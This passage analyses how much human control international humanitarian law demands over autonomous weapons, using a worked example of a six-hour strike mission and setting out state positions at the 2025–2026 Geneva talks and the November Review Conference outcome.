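A reviewer who checks only that a target is male fails the broader requirement, because control and judgement have to ensure compliance with the law, and that check does not verify that the target is a fighter. But relying on that check already breaches the existing duty to take precautions, so the Geneva text adds little unless states also say what a reviewer must know before approving a strike. Without that, its measures are as easy to satisfy as the rule that every weapon must depend on a person.

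### A commander who launches a weapon for six hours

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers in a fixed area of 20 square kilometres. The weapon searches for six hours and then disarms itself, and nobody approves the individual strikes.

This weapon clearly falls within the definition, because the commander chose a class of targets and left the weapon to find them. It might have fallen outside the definition if she had chosen the targets herself. In den Bosch distinguished a class of targets from a "specific group", such as a particular formation that the attack's planners have identified. If the commander had found four launchers in a photograph and sent the weapon after those four, she would apparently have made the selection, and the weapon would only have carried it out.

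She has limited the type of target, the duration and the area, as the December draft asks. Six hours is acceptable if she can anticipate and limit the effects for all of that time. The ICRC told the group that its draft set no maximum time or area, and that the details would vary from weapon to weapon.

Suppose the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a launcher, and ten civilian vehicles an hour enter the area. Sixty will enter during the mission. If the errors are independent, the chance that the weapon attacks at least one of them is

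1 − 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 26%

If she shortens the mission to one hour at night, when only two vehicles pass, the chance falls to about 1%. She has controlled the weapon's effects far better, even though its accuracy is unchanged. She could do this only because she knew the weapon's error rate and the traffic on the roads, so weakening the clause on understanding matters.

The rest of the December measures are quite easy for her to meet. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission without human intervention. Someone must be able to deactivate it in time "and/or" it must have a mechanism such as self-destruction or self-deactivation. The "and/or" seems to make a timer enough, even if she cannot call the weapon back.

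That is a serious weakness if conditions change. A market might open in the fourth hour, or refugees might come down a road that was empty at dawn. IHL requires her to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful, but with no view of the area she would not know that conditions had changed. Her information has to remain accurate for as long as the weapon is searching. If she can predict the traffic for only two hours, she should limit the search to two hours or keep a way to stop the weapon.

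Ireland proposed a stricter rule, requiring that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore objected that this would mean constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible when a system has seconds to stop an incoming missile. The objection is convincing for missile defence but less so for a weapon that flies around for six hours, which a commander would have time to recall. States could have required an abort link for slow missions and exempted fast defensive ones.

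With good information and a short enough mission, the commander could satisfy the text without approving any shot. She also made decisions that an investigator could examine. If she sent the weapon over a busy road for six hours because she didn't bother to ask about traffic, the army could discipline her. Whether a court could convict her of a war crime would again depend on what she knew.

### The case against new rules

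The United States objects to both a treaty and the word "control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March 2025 and again in March 2026, US delegates said that IHL does not require the proposed standards of human control and that these standards could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities. The delegates suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

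"Good faith" is a low standard for the 20-second reviewer, who meets it if he honestly believes the software is right. "Care" would be a higher standard, depending on how much care the army expects.

The United States' own rules are more detailed. Sari (2026) cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which defines an operator as a person. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not fix them, because the amount that suits a missile defence system may be far too little for a drone over a city. It also requires a weapon to keep its engagements within a time and area that match its commander's intentions, and to stop or request further input if it can't. The commander with the six-hour mission would easily comply with these rules.

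Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them. This lets investigators link named officials to decisions about design, a subject dropped from the Geneva text. But a government can rewrite its own directive at any time. The update the president ordered in June 2026 was due around the time the Geneva session ended.

Russia accepts the word "control", which the United States rejects. Its delegate called human control important for complying with IHL, but said that each state should decide what form it takes. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Both countries would let the army that employs a reviewer decide how much he must know.

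Türkiye joined the consensus on conditions that it read into the record. It said that the word "must" in the text describes obligations a state already has, so it cannot bind Türkiye to Additional Protocol I, which Türkiye has not joined. It also said that the report should not become the basis for a treaty. In its view, control and human judgement do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase, and a weapon may act autonomously within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. Türkiye also wanted nothing in the report to restrict legitimate research or industry, which is a practical concern because the Kargu-2 is made there.

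These governments are right that existing law already applies, and the 20-second check shows that bad practice can be found unlawful without a new instrument. Their argument is weaker on enforcement, because armed forces usually investigate their own breaches.

### The case for a treaty

Panama made the accountability argument almost exactly as philosophers do. Its delegate told the group that human control is needed to determine who would be legally responsible if the use of an autonomous weapon broke the law or amounted to a war crime. Austria had more practical reasons: it wants legal clarity and fears that many national interpretations would undermine IHL. A soldier might then meet one ally's standard of control but not another's.

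Support has grown steadily. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes a September 2025 joint statement in which 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority. By the middle of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). These totals measure slightly different things, and a majority cannot overrule the other states.

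The ICRC wants binding rules, but it told the group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, and not necessarily the weapon itself. In March, the ICRC (2026) had linked this control to the assessments that IHL already requires people to make in each context. On this view, the commander with good information about her 20 square kilometres has enough control, but the reviewer who sees only a name and a score does not.

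It also asked states not to present the limits on targets, time and area as optional. Canada argued that the measures should depend on the context and that states were not obliged to apply all of them together. Canada is right that a naval mine and an air defence gun need different limits. But an army that can choose which limits apply may choose the ones that restrict it least, and an investigator would then struggle to show that anyone had broken a rule.

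In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) proposed two further rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. A farmhouse is a military objective only while soldiers are using it. A tank's status does not depend on how it is being used, so a commander who launches a weapon against tanks has less to predict.

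A ban on targeting people would directly address Sparrow's example, since a weapon that may attack only objects should never be aimed at a column of surrendering soldiers. It would also rule out a drone that hunts named men. It might not affect Lavender as long as people still decide on each strike.

Human Rights Watch wants the same ban and a reference to human rights law, but was willing to leave both for later negotiations. Stop Killer Robots had asked in March for a clear statement that chains of command must always be human. Its concern was justified, but people in a chain of command can also pass a machine's mistake from one to the next.

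### The Review Conference in November

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the elements. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing, and had asked for negotiations on a protocol. A group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol.

On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished. JURIST attributes the failure to agree on treaty negotiations to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which raised procedural objections and said that existing law was enough.

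The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots complained that the weakened mandate would delay a ban on weapons that target people.

Thöni has a point, since the group previously had only to formulate elements and now has to draft an instrument. The drafters could use the time to restore the references to design and specify what information a person needs before approving a target. But the states that removed wording in September can remove it again, and any one of them can refuse a binding protocol in 2028.

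Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the need for consensus had blocked similar bans. A majority could then agree on stronger rules without waiting for the United States or Russia. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and neither country has joined either of the earlier treaties.
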